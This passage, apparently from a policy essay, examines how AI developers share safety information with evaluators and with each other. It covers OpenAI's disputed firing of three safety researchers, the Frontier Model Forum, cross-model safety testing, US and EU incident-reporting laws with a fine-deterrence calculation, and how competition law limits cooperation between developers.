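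OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has raised doubts about whether employees can safely talk to evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Mikita Balesni also worked on. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't publish details.

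The researchers dispute this. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told orally he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR.

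The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it penalised a breach of confidentiality, and developers need to be able to penalise such breaches if they are to let evaluators in at all. If the researchers' account is accurate, it penalised people for helping with enforcement, and models of peer incentives predict that such penalties do great harm. Either way, employees who don't know what the three were penalised for may decide it is safest to say little. OpenAI did choose METR as one of its assessors the following month, so the researchers' worst fears haven't come true.

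European law provides a stronger incentive. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable general-purpose models and fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether developers give evaluators better access under this threat than they do voluntarily.

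### Safety findings

The danger with safety findings is that developers will share too few. Companies share them with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

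Restricting the information to members gives companies a reason to join but little reason to report anything once they have joined, because the other members can't punish a company, or respond tit-for-tat, when it hides a finding they have never heard of. Published accounts don't show how much each member contributes, so there is no way to tell whether some are free-riding.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic explained the exercise by saying no single team can think of every useful test. It also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards.

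Mandal and colleagues' model fits this kind of exchange well. A developer gains when its rival looks unsafe, but it also knows that the rival is reporting on its models, so reciprocity could lead both companies to write more lenient test reports. Comparing their reports with an independent evaluator's results on the same models would help to reveal this.

The companies kept competing in other ways. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models because OpenAI had broken its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. This supports Askell and colleagues' argument that companies can cooperate on safety while competing elsewhere.

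Sharing is harder when a finding would help rivals build better models. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but METR was investigating how fast AI is speeding up AI research, which is also one of the most important questions for safety. The race model suggests that the developer furthest ahead has the most to lose by explaining how it got there. Readers can't judge how many of the redactions were necessary.

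Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents:

| Law | What large developers must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
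| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and regulators would discover one in five hidden incidents. The fine for hiding one would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting worthwhile. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, although hiding an incident might involve several violations. The European maximum would exceed $50 million for any company with revenue above about $1.7 billion.

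Better detection would also help. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and if these protections raised the chance of discovery to four in five, a fine of $12.5 million would be enough. A small fine may also deter companies more than its size suggests, since few want to explain to customers and investors why they broke a safety law.

These laws require developers to send information to governments, but not to their competitors. California plans to publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027. Other developers may learn from it that a certain kind of failure has happened, but perhaps not soon enough or in enough detail to prevent the next one. A regulator could do more by passing technical warnings to all developers within days.

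American and European competition law limits what developers can arrange for themselves by prohibiting agreements between competitors that unduly restrict competition. Developers take little legal risk when they share a method for blocking a dangerous request, but much more when they share prices, product plans or release dates. Agreeing to delay new models is also much riskier, because it keeps products from customers. In the US, a company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and anyone harmed can sue for three times their loss.

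The same rules make it harder for developers to punish each other. If four developers shut a fifth out of their test suite for failing to contribute, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott, especially if the fifth couldn't compete without the suite. The four would be safer with written criteria, an independent operator and a right of appeal. Having a regulator impose the penalty under its own legal powers would avoid most of the problem, since the developers wouldn't be agreeing among themselves to exclude anyone.

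It is hard to know how much sharing competition law prevents, because a company that would rather keep a finding secret can give the law as its reason. Competition authorities could test this by stating in advance which exchanges they consider lawful, then seeing whether developers share more.
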